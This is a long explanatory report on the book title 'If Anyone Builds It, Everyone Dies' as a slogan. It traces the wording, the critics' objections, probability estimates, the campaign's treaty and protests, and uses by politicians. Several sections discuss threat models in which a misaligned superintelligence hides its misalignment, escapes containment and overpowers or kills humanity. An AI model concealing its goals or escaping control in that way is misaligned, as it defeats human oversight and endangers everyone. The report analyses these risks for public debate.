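# "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies": the book title as a slogan

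## The book, its title and its abbreviations

"If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is a warning about artificial intelligence and the title of a book that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. "It" is artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. No such system existed when the book came out. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would kill every human, and they say they want the book to persuade enough leaders and ordinary citizens of the danger in time to prevent it.

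Both men work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky co-founded it and Soares is its president. MIRI used to focus on technical research into alignment, the problem of giving an AI system goals that people would want it to have. It then put policy and communications first, with the stated aim of convincing major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide", where "frontier" means the most advanced (MIRI, 2024). The book is part of that effort, and MIRI's July 2025 newsletter described it as the institute's "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public".

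Little, Brown and Company published the American edition on 16 September 2025, with the subtitle *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. The British edition, from the Penguin imprint Bodley Head, is subtitled *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*. The book is short, at about 60,000 words, and aimed at a broad audience. It appeared on the *New York Times* bestseller lists of 5 October 2025 for hardcover nonfiction and for combined print and e-book nonfiction. A Spanish translation existed by June 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026).

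Jakub Kraus summarises the book's argument in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a review for the legal and security site Lawfare. Engineers build a modern AI system by running an optimisation process over trillions of words, rather than by writing it line by line. The process adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, but nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will do. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as "grown, not crafted". They argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals, in the sense that a chess program pursues a win, and that these goals may be strange. Evolution, for example, favoured humans who survived and reproduced, but humans ended up craving ice cream. In their view, a superintelligence with strange goals would have little reason to keep people around, and it would win a conflict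 with them because it could think thousands of times faster than a person, copy itself in minutes and find strategies that nobody had foreseen. They therefore want an international moratorium on work towards superintelligence. Kraus finds the case vivid but unproven, since nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, whether a hostile AI would prevail, or how the world will change before one exists.

### Earlier wordings

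Yudkowsky had been making the same claim at greater length for years. On 1 April 2022 he announced a new strategy for MIRI, "death with dignity", on LessWrong, an internet forum he had founded about reasoning and AI. The date suggested a joke, though Kraus describes it as only "ostensibly" one. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard", and that survival was "unattainable". The post already contains the idea behind the title's "anyone", because he added that if the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. The title's "if" is harder to find in the post, since Yudkowsky wrote as though somebody was going to build such an AI whatever anyone else did.

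Yudkowsky's article in TIME on 29 March 2023 is closer to the title. An open letter published that day called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI, "under anything remotely ...", was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". A few paragraphs later he predicted that "if somebody builds a too-powerful AI, under present conditions", every human being and all biological life would die.

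Two days later, he defended the article against readers who thought he had proposed nuclear strikes. He restated its message as "If anyone anywhere builds a sufficiently powerful AI", then "everyone will die", with the condition "under anything remotely like present conditions" between the two halves. Without that condition and a few modifiers, the sentence is very nearly the book's title.

The wording had not settled yet. *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* has the line "we are all going to die". A commenter on *Communications in hard mode*, a LessWrong post about a new job at MIRI, phrased the claim as "if we build it, we all die" when disputing it. "We" is weaker here than "anyone", since a reader could take it to mean one country or company and conclude that somebody else might manage better.

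The exact six words appear in MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), dated 14 June. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had argued, in a reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, that the US government should not race to develop superintelligence, and the newsletter gives the sentence, in quotation marks, as the reason. The word "anyone" answers the proposal to win a race, because it means the outcome is the same whoever finishes first. Bensinger had made that outcome conditional on the field continuing as it was, which the newsletter omits. The same issue lists a book among the projects MIRI was "currently exploring". Soares said in May 2025 that work on the book had taken over a year, so the slogan and the book date from about the same months.

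### The title and the longer claim

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and relying on something like "the present understanding of AI", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". In this report, "the qualified thesis" means this full claim, and "the bare title" means the six words on the cover, which leave out both conditions.

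| Date and place | Who builds | What they build | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023, TIME | "somebody" | "a too-powerful AI" | "under present conditions" | all humans and all biological life die |
| 31 March 2023, note added to the article | "anyone anywhere" | "a sufficiently powerful AI" | "anything remotely like present conditions" | "everyone will die" |
| 14 June 2024, newsletter of MIRI | "anyone" | "it" | none | "everyone dies" |
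| September 2025, text of the book | "any company or group" | "an artificial superintelligence" | current techniques and present understanding, or anything like them | everyone on Earth will die |
| September 2025, cover of the book | "anyone" | "it" | none | "everyone dies" |

The phrase "anything remotely like" appears in the longer versions from 2023 to 2025, so the authors did not add the condition later to answer critics of the title. Readers have since disagreed about whether its absence from the cover matters.

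Directly after the qualified thesis, Yudkowsky and Soares write, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." They call the thesis the most direct extrapolation from the evidence and from how institutions are behaving. They also say the situation "is not hopeless", because people can still prevent the creation of superintelligence. On the book's website, under the question *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they say they do not intend the title to convey complete certainty, and compare it to shouting at a friend who is about to drink poison.

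Readers also need context to know what "it" refers to. The publisher's description provides that context by saying that the world is racing to build "something truly new under the sun", and then ends with the title as an ordinary sentence. Before the book was published, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used its title as the heading of a blog post. He called the book "rather self-explanatorily-titled" but still explained what "it" meant.

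### Reactions in May 2025

Soares, posting as So8res, announced the book on LessWrong on 14 May 2025 in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*. He wrote that many people were alarmed about AI but worried about sounding alarmist, and that the book was an attempt to break that logjam.

Several readers liked the title immediately. One wrote, "Love the title". Another agreed, arguing that nobody can present the idea of AI doom without sounding alarmist, so an author may as well use plain English that readers cannot misunderstand. This reader contrasted the title with "AI safety", a term they thought other people had co-opted. One reader complained at length about the cover's typography and concluded that the title was good but the cover was bad.

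One commenter expected that "almost everyone will just bounce off this title". They took it to express about 90% confidence in extinction, and recalled a survey in which fewer than 1% of AI researchers were that confident. They suggested that "If anyone builds it, we lose control" would be more defensible. People could survive losing control of an AI system, so this version makes a weaker claim. The commenter conceded that about 10,000 sales in a week could make a bestseller, so the book might succeed even if the title put off 99% of people.

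Somebody replied that people do read books whose titles they disagree with, and that most potential readers would have no firm opinion on the subject. They cited *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, a title that makes a strong claim and might attract a passer-by who had never thought about it.

Another reader was uneasy about the announcement because some of its praise came from MIRI's own staff, and asked how the book had fared with people who accept that AI could cause extinction but "aren't sold on the literal stated-with-certainty headline claim". Soares answered that the focus groups had been "more like completely uninformed folks than like informed skeptics", because the book was aimed at uninformed readers. Arguments for informed sceptics would go into the online supplement. His answer was about the whole book and he gave no figures, so it is weak evidence about the title. The comments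 are also a poor guide to public opinion, since they come from a forum where most people had known the argument for years. The bestseller lists show that the title did not keep buyers away in the first weeks, but they don't show how many buyers a milder title would have drawn.

"Will some people be turned off? Maybe", Yudkowsky told Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor, who called the book "unambiguously titled" in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (2025). But Yudkowsky said someone had to say what was happening and then see how the world responded.

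The subtitles also puzzled some people. One British commenter thought the American subtitle much more direct and called the British one "a breath of stale air", while another preferred the British one and thought it better suited to British nonfiction. The book's team replied that subtitles and covers have many stakeholders, and that the differences arose because separate publishers had their own sense of what suited their markets. An early British listing of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a third subtitle, *The Threat to Humanity of Superintelligent AI*, but the six-word title is the same in all three versions.

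### IABIED, IABI and IABED

The usual acronym is IABIED, from the first letters of the title's six words. It was in use before the book went on sale. A commenter under Soares's announcement wrote of "neither cover version of IABIED" while comparing the design with those of other bestsellers. LessWrong gives IABIED as the short form in its tag for announcements and reviews of the book. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, puts the acronym in brackets after the title in a reading list, *Why "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" matters*. *Asterisk* magazine published Clara Collier's critical review, *More Was Possible*, in September 2025 at a web address ending in "iabied".

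In all of these, the letters stand for the book. The philosopher William MacAskill uses a shorter form, IABI, in the phrase "the IABI perspective", where it stands for a position that a person can hold or reject without having read the book. IABI covers only the first four words of the title and omits "Everyone Dies". IABED, which leaves out the "It", is rare.

The full sentence had been a name for the position from the start. MIRI used it that way in 2024, and a commenter in the announcement thread remarked that the AI companies simply ignored MIRI's claim that "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". Publication gave the claim a fixed wording that strangers would recognise. A snowclone also requires recognisable wording, because it reuses a familiar phrase as a template, keeping some words and replacing others, as parodists of the title soon did.

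## What the sentence claims and what it leaves out

The title is a conditional sentence. It gives no date for superintelligence and no probability that anyone will build one, so someone who expects a worldwide ban to hold can still agree with it. Most arguments about it have been over who counts as "anyone", what "it" covers and whether literally everyone would die.

### "If" and "anyone"

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, separates the title from two other points in the book: that humanity could plausibly build superintelligence with something like modern methods, and that people should take dramatic action to stop building it until better methods exist. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the title's conditional claim as "an easy call", but do not think it is easy to tell whether somebody will build a superintelligence soon. Harms dislikes the word "doomer" because, he writes, MIRI predicts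 "conditional doom, but also conditional hope".

The conditional could be shown false only if somebody built a superintelligence and people survived. A permanent ban would leave it untested. In elementary logic, a conditional with a false first half counts as true, so the sentence would be true by default if nobody ever built a superintelligence. The title is plainly meant to claim more than that, since the American subtitle includes the words "would kill us all".

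"Anyone" includes careful and well-meaning builders, so people who trust a particular company or government to build "it" well dispute the word. People who only expect a careful company to stop in time do not dispute it, because a company that stops has not built "it".

A single safe superintelligence would prove the sentence false, but it might not make people safe, since the next builder might be careless. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, rejects the title but shares this worry. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he writes that many of the reasons for hope "require that all AI companies with dangerous models implement safety measures competently". Harms adds that even if nearly every superintelligence were aligned, one rogue superintelligence could hold humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill all organic life.

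### "It"

Only the word "it" in the title can convey the conditions of the qualified thesis. *The title is reasonable*, a LessWrong post defending the wording, interprets "it" as an AI smart enough to defeat humanity with confidence. That can include a moderately powerful AI, if it understands how to gain more power without getting caught. The post interprets "current techniques" as any opaque training process whose users cannot make a decent guess about how powerful the next system will be or how it will handle unusual cases.

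On this reading, many apparent objections do not contradict the title. For example, someone may expect researchers to learn to understand the inner workings of AI systems well enough to predict the next generation. A superintelligence built with that knowledge would fall outside the qualified thesis, as would narrow systems for medical research, for which the book expresses some hope.

This reading makes the sentence harder to refute. If "it" must by definition be able to defeat humanity, nobody can object that a superintelligence might be too weak to win. If people survive because they learned something useful along the way, the post's author would say that their understanding was no longer anywhere near the current one. A safe superintelligence would then be evidence of better methods, not a counterexample. The author concedes that the book is "slightly unclear" about what counts as current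 techniques.

Some critics think "it" is the wrong concept. They see no sharp line between AI that can outthink humanity and AI that cannot, and they want to keep making a takeover harder as systems improve. Shlegeris makes the related complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares reason about arbitrarily intelligent machines. He finds their arguments much stronger for those than for an AI barely smart enough to count as superhuman.

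### "Everyone dies"

Literal extinction is a strong claim, because one lasting group of survivors would make it false. That would be so even if the survivors were few, unhappy and permanently under the control of AI systems, with no say over the future.

*The title is reasonable* expresses only about 60% confidence that everyone would die if anyone built "it", but about 80% confidence that the results would be "unrecoverably catastrophic". The 20-point difference covers disasters with survivors. Its author suggests "If anyone builds it, everyone loses" as a title that more people worried about AI could have supported, but admits that it doesn't quite work.

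Shlegeris also doubts that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone while taking over. He expects a wildly superintelligent AI to cause fewer deaths than one barely able to win, because the weaker system might have to kill people to get their resources even if it preferred not to. When a commenter pointed out that he had left this disagreement out of his main text, he explained that he automatically reads "AI kills everyone" as "AI takeover".

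The usual argument that some people would survive is that an AI with even a slight fondness for people would give up little by sparing them. The post's author replies that it would give up a lot, because an AI that held back from using up the Earth as fast as possible would lose many galaxies' worth of resources through the delay. It would therefore have to care about people quite a lot. Some readers hope that an AI might keep humans as pets. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the pets people keep are dogs, which were bred from wolves, and that an AI might change its humans in a similar way.

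The difference between extinction and permanent subjection may not matter much to somebody deciding whether to permit superintelligence. The post's author compares the title to a hypothetical 1950s book called "Nuclear War would kill us all", which would have been wrong about survivors but not unreasonable. The difference does affect whether the sentence is true and how estimates compare, because many published figures for AI "doom" count takeovers that leave people alive.

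### Shlegeris's objection

Shlegeris, who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, has some sympathy for the qualified thesis that if anyone built superintelligence with current techniques, in a world like today's, everyone would die. His "huge problem" is that the book moves back and forth between this thesis and the unqualified claim in its title. He sets out two ways to get from the thesis to the title's claim.

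One argument that everyone will die adds the premise that the world will still look much like today's when superintelligence arrives, either because it arrives very soon or because weaker AI has little effect before then. Shlegeris made this argument himself about five years before the book and once took it to be Yudkowsky and Soares's argument too. He no longer attributes it to them, because they take no position on when superintelligence will arrive and do not want to argue that weaker AI will be unimportant.

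On the other route, the world may be very different by the time superintelligence is built. That might be decades away, powerful AI might be in use for years beforehand, and researchers might have become far better at getting AI systems to do what they want. This route needs the extra premise that none of these differences will change the outcome. Shlegeris thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares are confident of this premise, and that their book contains almost no support for it.

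He rejects the premise because he expects many chances to reduce the risk in the years before superintelligence. Researchers will have more powerful AI to help them, and they will have seen their systems take unintended actions with noticeably bad consequences. He would put most of the effort into using those chances. Both routes, as he lays them out, end in "everyone will die", which is a forecast, so both also depend on the assumption that somebody builds superintelligence.

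Several readers answered him in the comments. One pointed to the conditions in the book's first chapter and denied that the authors had ever implied the unconditional claim. This reader also thought the distinction would matter little in practice, because if nobody can stop superintelligence "as soon as it is technically possible", the world will not have changed enough to save anyone. In effect, this defends the first extra premise, that the world will still look much like today's. Another argued that titles have to simplify and that authors need not repeat a qualification every time. A third at first disliked the title but became more neutral after noticing that "it" could include the conditions.

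Another commenter defended the premise that the changes will not matter. They compared alignment research to alchemy, as the book does, and described Shlegeris's position as a plan to get from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years, with help from AI. Someone else said that the book clearly argues only for the qualified thesis, which they considered straightforwardly true. They thought the years before superintelligence would probably add to the danger, because the money invested by then would make it hard to stop.

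The same dispute came up in the comments on the post *The title is reasonable*. One commenter accused its author of a motte-and-bailey: asserting the bold claim that everyone will die on the current trajectory, barring a miracle or a long pause, then retreating under challenge to the modest claim that everyone would die if somebody scaled up today's methods directly to superintelligence. The commenter asked whether "present understanding" would still apply after a million AI systems, somewhat smarter than humans, had each spent 100 years on the problem. The author replied that ordinary progress at current rates clearly falls short of what the book means, but accepted that people could reasonably disagree about how much progress would be enough.

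That question matters more than the words missing from the cover. If a vast amount of research by AI systems still counts as "anything remotely like the present understanding", the qualified thesis is nearly as broad as the bare title, and the book needs an argument that such research would fail. If it does not count, the qualified thesis is much easier to defend, but it may not describe how anyone will build superintelligence.

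### Four subclaims

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, take the claim apart more formally. They work on safety cases, the structured arguments that engineers use to justify running a dangerous system such as a nuclear plant, and they used the book to test a method for checking whether decision-makers understand such an argument. Their version of the claim is that if anyone builds superintelligence using current techniques, "it causes civilisational catastrophe". That outcome is weaker than "everyone dies". They divide the claim into four subclaims, all of which have to hold:

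- **Reachable:** current techniques can produce superintelligence. Capability grows with computing power and data, and no barrier stands in the way.
- **Unaligned:** systems that people grow in this way are not aligned with human survival. Nobody can specify or inspect their goals, most goals give them a reason to seek power, and mere indifference to people is enough to be lethal.
- **Overpowers:** a misaligned superintelligence escapes containment and gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
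- **Irreversible:** the first lethal failure is final, and the AI conceals its misalignment until people have already lost control.

Two of the questions that Kraus called unsettled in Lawfare correspond to subclaims: how hard alignment is (Unaligned) and whether a hostile AI would win (Overpowers). No subclaim covers his question about what happens before superintelligence arrives, although Shlegeris's objection depends on the answer.

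"Reachable" differs from the other items on the list because the sentence already begins with "if". If current techniques cannot produce superintelligence, the claim about what would follow could still be correct, just as "if you fell from that cliff, you would die" can be true of a cliff that nobody can climb. But the warning would be much less urgent, and the case for acting now would be much weaker.

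Each added subclaim makes the whole claim less likely. Someone who is 90% sure of each of the four subclaims, and treats them as independent, should be only about 66% sure of the whole, since 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656. Without Reachable, the figure is 73%. To be 98% sure of all four, they would need to be about 99.5% sure of each.

Independence is a strong assumption here. An AI that can overpower humanity can probably also hide its intentions, so Irreversible is more likely if Overpowers is true. If each subclaim has a 90% probability and we assume nothing about how they are related, the probability that all of them are true could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. These figures show only how much confidence in each step the conclusion requires, and are not estimates of the danger.

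Barrett and colleagues suspect that nobody could dismiss every serious objection to the book's argument. They say superintelligence has no predecessors and no mature theory, so people can judge the quality of the reasoning about it but cannot check that reasoning against experience. They also note that the case for an international treaty requires showing that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments must enact it now. They think the book argues for these two further claims far less fully.

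### The estimate by Bentham's Bulldog

The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog set out his own chain of five points at which disaster might be averted. He gave each a probability, assuming disaster had not been averted at any earlier point.

| What might prevent disaster | Chance that it does | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
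| Ordinary training turns out to align them | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

He considers even 2.6% appallingly high and calls himself a "rosy optimist" by the standards of people who have studied the subject. The figure includes futures in which humanity survives without power, so his estimate for literal extinction from this cause should be lower.

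Harms replied that the calculation commits what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Splitting an event into many stages and giving each a moderate probability can make almost anything look unlikely. People tend to revise their views too little after supposing that an earlier stage has failed, and they overlook other paths to the same result. In Harms's example of the opposite effect, a 99% chance of humanity surviving superintelligence in each of the next 100 years implies a 63% chance that it kills everyone.

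Bentham's Bulldog knew of the fallacy and had answered that his probabilities were explicitly conditional. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Harms does find some double counting. For instance, Bentham's Bulldog lists shaping an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards desired behaviour, as one reason to expect better alignment methods, but by that stage he has already supposed that this failed. Harms's criticism of the other alignment stage is less secure. He took "RLHF", reinforcement learning from human feedback, to mean one specific technique, and later conceded that much of his criticism there might fail if the term meant ordinary alignment methods in general.

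Harms points out that some of the stages do not contradict the title. Humanity might never build superintelligence, perhaps because a near miss frightens governments into a ban, but the authors never denied that. Harms would keep two stages: people might not build it, and if they do, it might be fine. If somebody does build a full superintelligence, only the two alignment stages and the AI's possible weakness still offer protection, and the risk by the blogger's own numbers is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 7%. This is far below the authors' confidence, but nearly three times the headline figure.

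Harms also counts deaths from misuse. The title gives no cause of death, so it would also be true if a superintelligence killed everyone on its owner's orders. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI at about 8%. Harms admits that counting these cases is close to a motte-and-bailey, because the book is about AI systems with goals of their own. He defends counting them by arguing that misuse is also a reason to halt development.

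### How much risk the policy needs

The title has no "probably", and some readers think it claims more than the book needs to prove. One reviewer, who finished the book unsure about existential risk, wrote on LessWrong that the title set an "unreasonably high" burden of proof. The reviewer accepted at least a 10% chance that more than half of humanity would die or suffer severely, and would instantly press a button that paused AI without side effects. A commenter on *The title is reasonable* thought the authors were more than 98% confident, which seemed indefensible on such a complex question. The commenter thought a figure above 20% was easy to defend and high enough to support many of the authors' conclusions.

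Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, write in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book's title would lead a reader to expect plenty of evidence that everyone will die, but that the book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead. Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true*, objects to treating a verdict on the book as a verdict on its title claim. He separates the soundness of the book's arguments from the truth of that claim and from the policy recommendation. Weak arguments can have a true conclusion, so the complaint about evidence gives readers a reason to withhold belief but does not show that the title claim is false.

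Harms says the book argues for a claim about the world, not for a level of confidence in it. He thinks a non-expert who became as pessimistic as its authors after reading one short book would be making a mistake. Yudkowsky declines to give a probability, but Harms guesses that Yudkowsky's would be about 99% if someone built a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI and William MacAskill debated whether the policy needs anything like that figure. MacAskill, who had criticised the book, puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40% and favours pursuing many partial remedies at once, including ways to slow development at the critical stage. Bensinger replied that optimism also depends on several claims all being true, and that since nobody should be more than 90% sure of all of them, a race to superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of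 ruin.

MacAskill replied that the book does not argue for a 10% chance of ruin, and that he had not been arguing against one. He accepted that someone could consistently believe that the risk was 10% and that only a global moratorium could reduce it, but he knew of nobody who did. He questioned how anyone could be so sure that all other work on the problem would be insufficient.

So a 10% risk could justify the same policy, but only with the further premise that nothing less drastic would lower the risk. The title does not supply that premise at any level of risk. Bensinger later said that agreement on slowing down and monitoring AI mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20%, 50% or higher. Shlegeris agreed that these weaker claims mattered most for decisions, but said that the book had chosen to emphasise a much stronger claim and that critics were entitled to answer it.

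## How supporters and critics use the phrase

MIRI uses the title as a complete warning for people who may never read the book, much as the publisher does in its description. The campaign's website address is the title's first four words run together.

### Advertising

In the summer of 2025, MIRI invited LessWrong readers to design advertisements for the book's September launch and offered up to four prizes of $1,000. It was considering a billboard in San Francisco and posters on the New York subway and the Washington Metro. Several people posted drafts, and much of the discussion was about how strangers would interpret them.

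One draft used the line "This is not a metaphor". A reader liked it, but others thought it would baffle anyone outside the forum, and one of them asked why anybody would have taken the title for a metaphor. Another draft included the word "unaligned", which a commenter thought many passers-by would not understand. Some designs looked like film or television advertisements. A commenter warned that people expect such posters to be entertainment and was wary of big red letters on a black background. People could easily make that mistake with this title, since "everyone dies" would also suit a horror film.

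Another entrant wrote in a draft that superintelligence was close, that "it will kill everyone" and that "we must stop this". Someone helping to choose the advertisements objected to the first line, because the book takes no position on dates and a wrong forecast would damage credibility later. The entrant replied that advertisers rarely write "may" and that people need a reason to act now. Another commenter preferred to leave urgency out, and thought every extra step in an argument would lose part of the audience. They described the title as a narrow claim with the details "conveniently swept into the 'it'". Critics such as Shlegeris object to the title for compressing the details in this way.

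One advertising campaign for the book used the slogan "we wish we were exaggerating", according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The *Media Kit* on the book's website has artwork for a San Francisco billboard and advertisements on Semafor. It also quotes endorsements, though not every endorser accepts the title's claim. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubts that AI development is heading for human extinction but thinks the book's proposals "deserve serious consideration".

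### From slogan to treaty

The website's page *March to Stop Superintelligence* prints the title in capitals, followed by "So: don't build it". The organisers reason that if everyone dies no matter who builds a superintelligence, a country cannot protect its people by banning the work at home, because developers elsewhere would carry on until one succeeded. They therefore want a treaty among the major powers. MIRI first used "anyone" to argue against the idea that the United States should win a race, while the organisers' reasoning applies it to the idea of the United States stopping alone.

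A commenter on *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, a post by the page's designer, found this too defeatist. They thought an American slowdown of a few months to a year, at the right moment, could greatly reduce the risk. The designer agreed that a national ban would help somewhat, but expected it to be harder to win support for than a worldwide one, because most people would see it as giving up a lead for no reason.

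Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They begin with the book's qualified thesis but argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. The treaty would ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for training above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. Training on that scale needs thousands of specialised chips, so governments would find existing chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, which can make AI more capable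 without more computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years. They accept that the treaty would sacrifice some benefits of AI, give up the American lead and open some paths to authoritarian rule, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

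### Marches and protests

MIRI asks supporters to press their representatives for an international pause and to pledge to march in Washington. It will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge, because the organisers think a small march could send the wrong message. At one point the march page showed 1,056 pledges, about 1% of the target. This count is a poor measure of support for the slogan, because a pledge commits people to travel to Washington on an unknown date. The designer also wrote that MIRI had not yet promoted the march heavily.

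The comments on the designer's post give a better idea of how the wording affects sympathisers. One reader, who put the chance of the predicted outcome below 50%, might have joined the march but objected to a "we believe" statement made on behalf of everyone there. Another had pledged despite disagreeing with the book's thesis, and suspected the wording would deter others who simply agreed with "Don't build it". A third pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares mean "don't build it yet", since they would like superintelligence to exist eventually. The designer expected a march of that size to need broader appeal, and had suggested the alternative "Build an Off Switch" to MIRI.

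At least one protest has taken its name from the title. In *'If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies' AI Safety Vigil*, Fitzgerald invited people to Union Square Park in New York, in parallel with protests elsewhere by the campaign group PauseAI, and 24 people went. Fitzgerald called for binding regulation that puts safety above profit, which is a much looser demand than a worldwide ban. The invitation also listed nearer harms, including price gouging and lost jobs.

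Other protesters use different slogans. Posters by the group Stop AI read "AI will kill us all", without the title's "if". In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, wennerberg (2026) mentions them with some approval for their clarity. After a march on AI companies' offices in San Francisco in March 2026, the organiser Michaël Trazzi listed "Your safety plan will fail" among his favourite signs. Trazzi wanted each company's leaders to promise a pause if every other major lab agreed to one, according to exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026). The slogan for a national walkout on 20 October 2026 was "Freeze AI Now!", and the partners named in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* range from National Nurses United to the Women's March. People can join such a walkout to protect their jobs, whereas the book's title gives only extinction as a reason to act,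 which is the reason that most divides people.

### Politicians

Representative Brad Sherman of California held up the book at a congressional hearing in January 2026 and, according to a viewer's rough transcript, recommended it and said that "the title tells it all". MIRI recalled the event in its post for the book's first anniversary.

Sherman cited the title again on 14 June 2026, in a graduation speech at the University of California, Los Angeles, which his office published as *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026). He said humanity "may luck out", because the most powerful computers so far do not seem to care if people unplug them. He then used the title to present the opposite possibility: "On the other hand, look at the title of the new bestseller". He added that, in the authors' view, a self-aware AI would find humanity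 annoying and threatening. However, their argument needs only an AI that is indifferent to people.

Sherman's own bill would fund research into a "small box on top of the big box", a monitor to stop an AI from developing ambition or a survival instinct. He did not propose a ban, though he suggested the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for controlling the technology. His worry predates the book, since he warned UCLA graduates about machines more intelligent than people in 2005. The book gave him a short way to express that worry and an object to hold up.

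Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar came closer to the book's policy on 3 September 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, describes a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI until a regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements. Sanders and Casar spoke of stopping "machines humans cannot control", which is closer to "we lose control", the milder ending a LessWrong commenter suggested for the title, than to "everyone dies". Their permanent ban also goes further than the proposal by Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a halt until people know how to build superintelligence safely. Perrigo (2026) reported for TIME, in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, that lawmakers in Britain were also seeking a ban.

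### The autumn of 2026

A few days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained in Fortune that Coxon had not said what people should do about the risk. The march page does include a demand, "So: don't build it".

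On 15 September the news site Zeteo published an essay by Soares and promised a sceptical one by the technology critic Paris Marx for the next day. The subheading introduced Soares as co-author of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Will Die", though the editor's note below it gave the title correctly. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* had made a similar mistake in April, printing "Everybody Dies". Neither error changes the meaning much, and both suggest that people remember the sentence's general form better than its exact words.

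Soares (2026) began *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* with a more careful claim than the book's title, writing that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything remotely like current techniques, "the most likely outcome" is that everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky had used almost the same qualification in TIME in 2023. Soares described "at least a 10% chance" of extinction as a "slightly weaker version" of this view, and said it had become mainstream among AI researchers. The two forecasts are far apart, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% expects people to survive.

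Not everyone liked the title better after the renewed attention. Williams (2026), in *Book review*, called it "hyperbolic" in November and said the book had not been on his reading list.

### Fatalism, other outcomes and alarm

Some critics think the phrase encourages people to give up. Albergotti wrote in Semafor that there might be no real choice and no clear plan, since humanity "has never stopped innovating, even in the face of grave risks". The organisers of the march answer that governments have stopped before, when they backed away from super-large nuclear warheads and some of the most dangerous biological weapons. The title leads to despair only if the reader also believes that somebody is bound to build superintelligence. Many readers do believe that, and the title gives them no reason to think otherwise, though the book insists that people can still prevent the disaster.

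Others say the phrase leaves out outcomes between safety and extinction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed in his review that AI might go rogue, that nobody has solved alignment and that governments should be more concerned, but denied that any of this meant everyone would literally die. Mowshowitz replied that if a superintelligence has a large chance of defeating humanity, as Marcus accepts, nobody should build one. That is a reason not to build superintelligence, but it does not answer Marcus's objection to the wording. The physicist Michael Nielsen recommended the book but worried about a different omission. He thinks even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners would be extremely destabilising at best and fatal at worst, so solving alignment would not make it safe to build.

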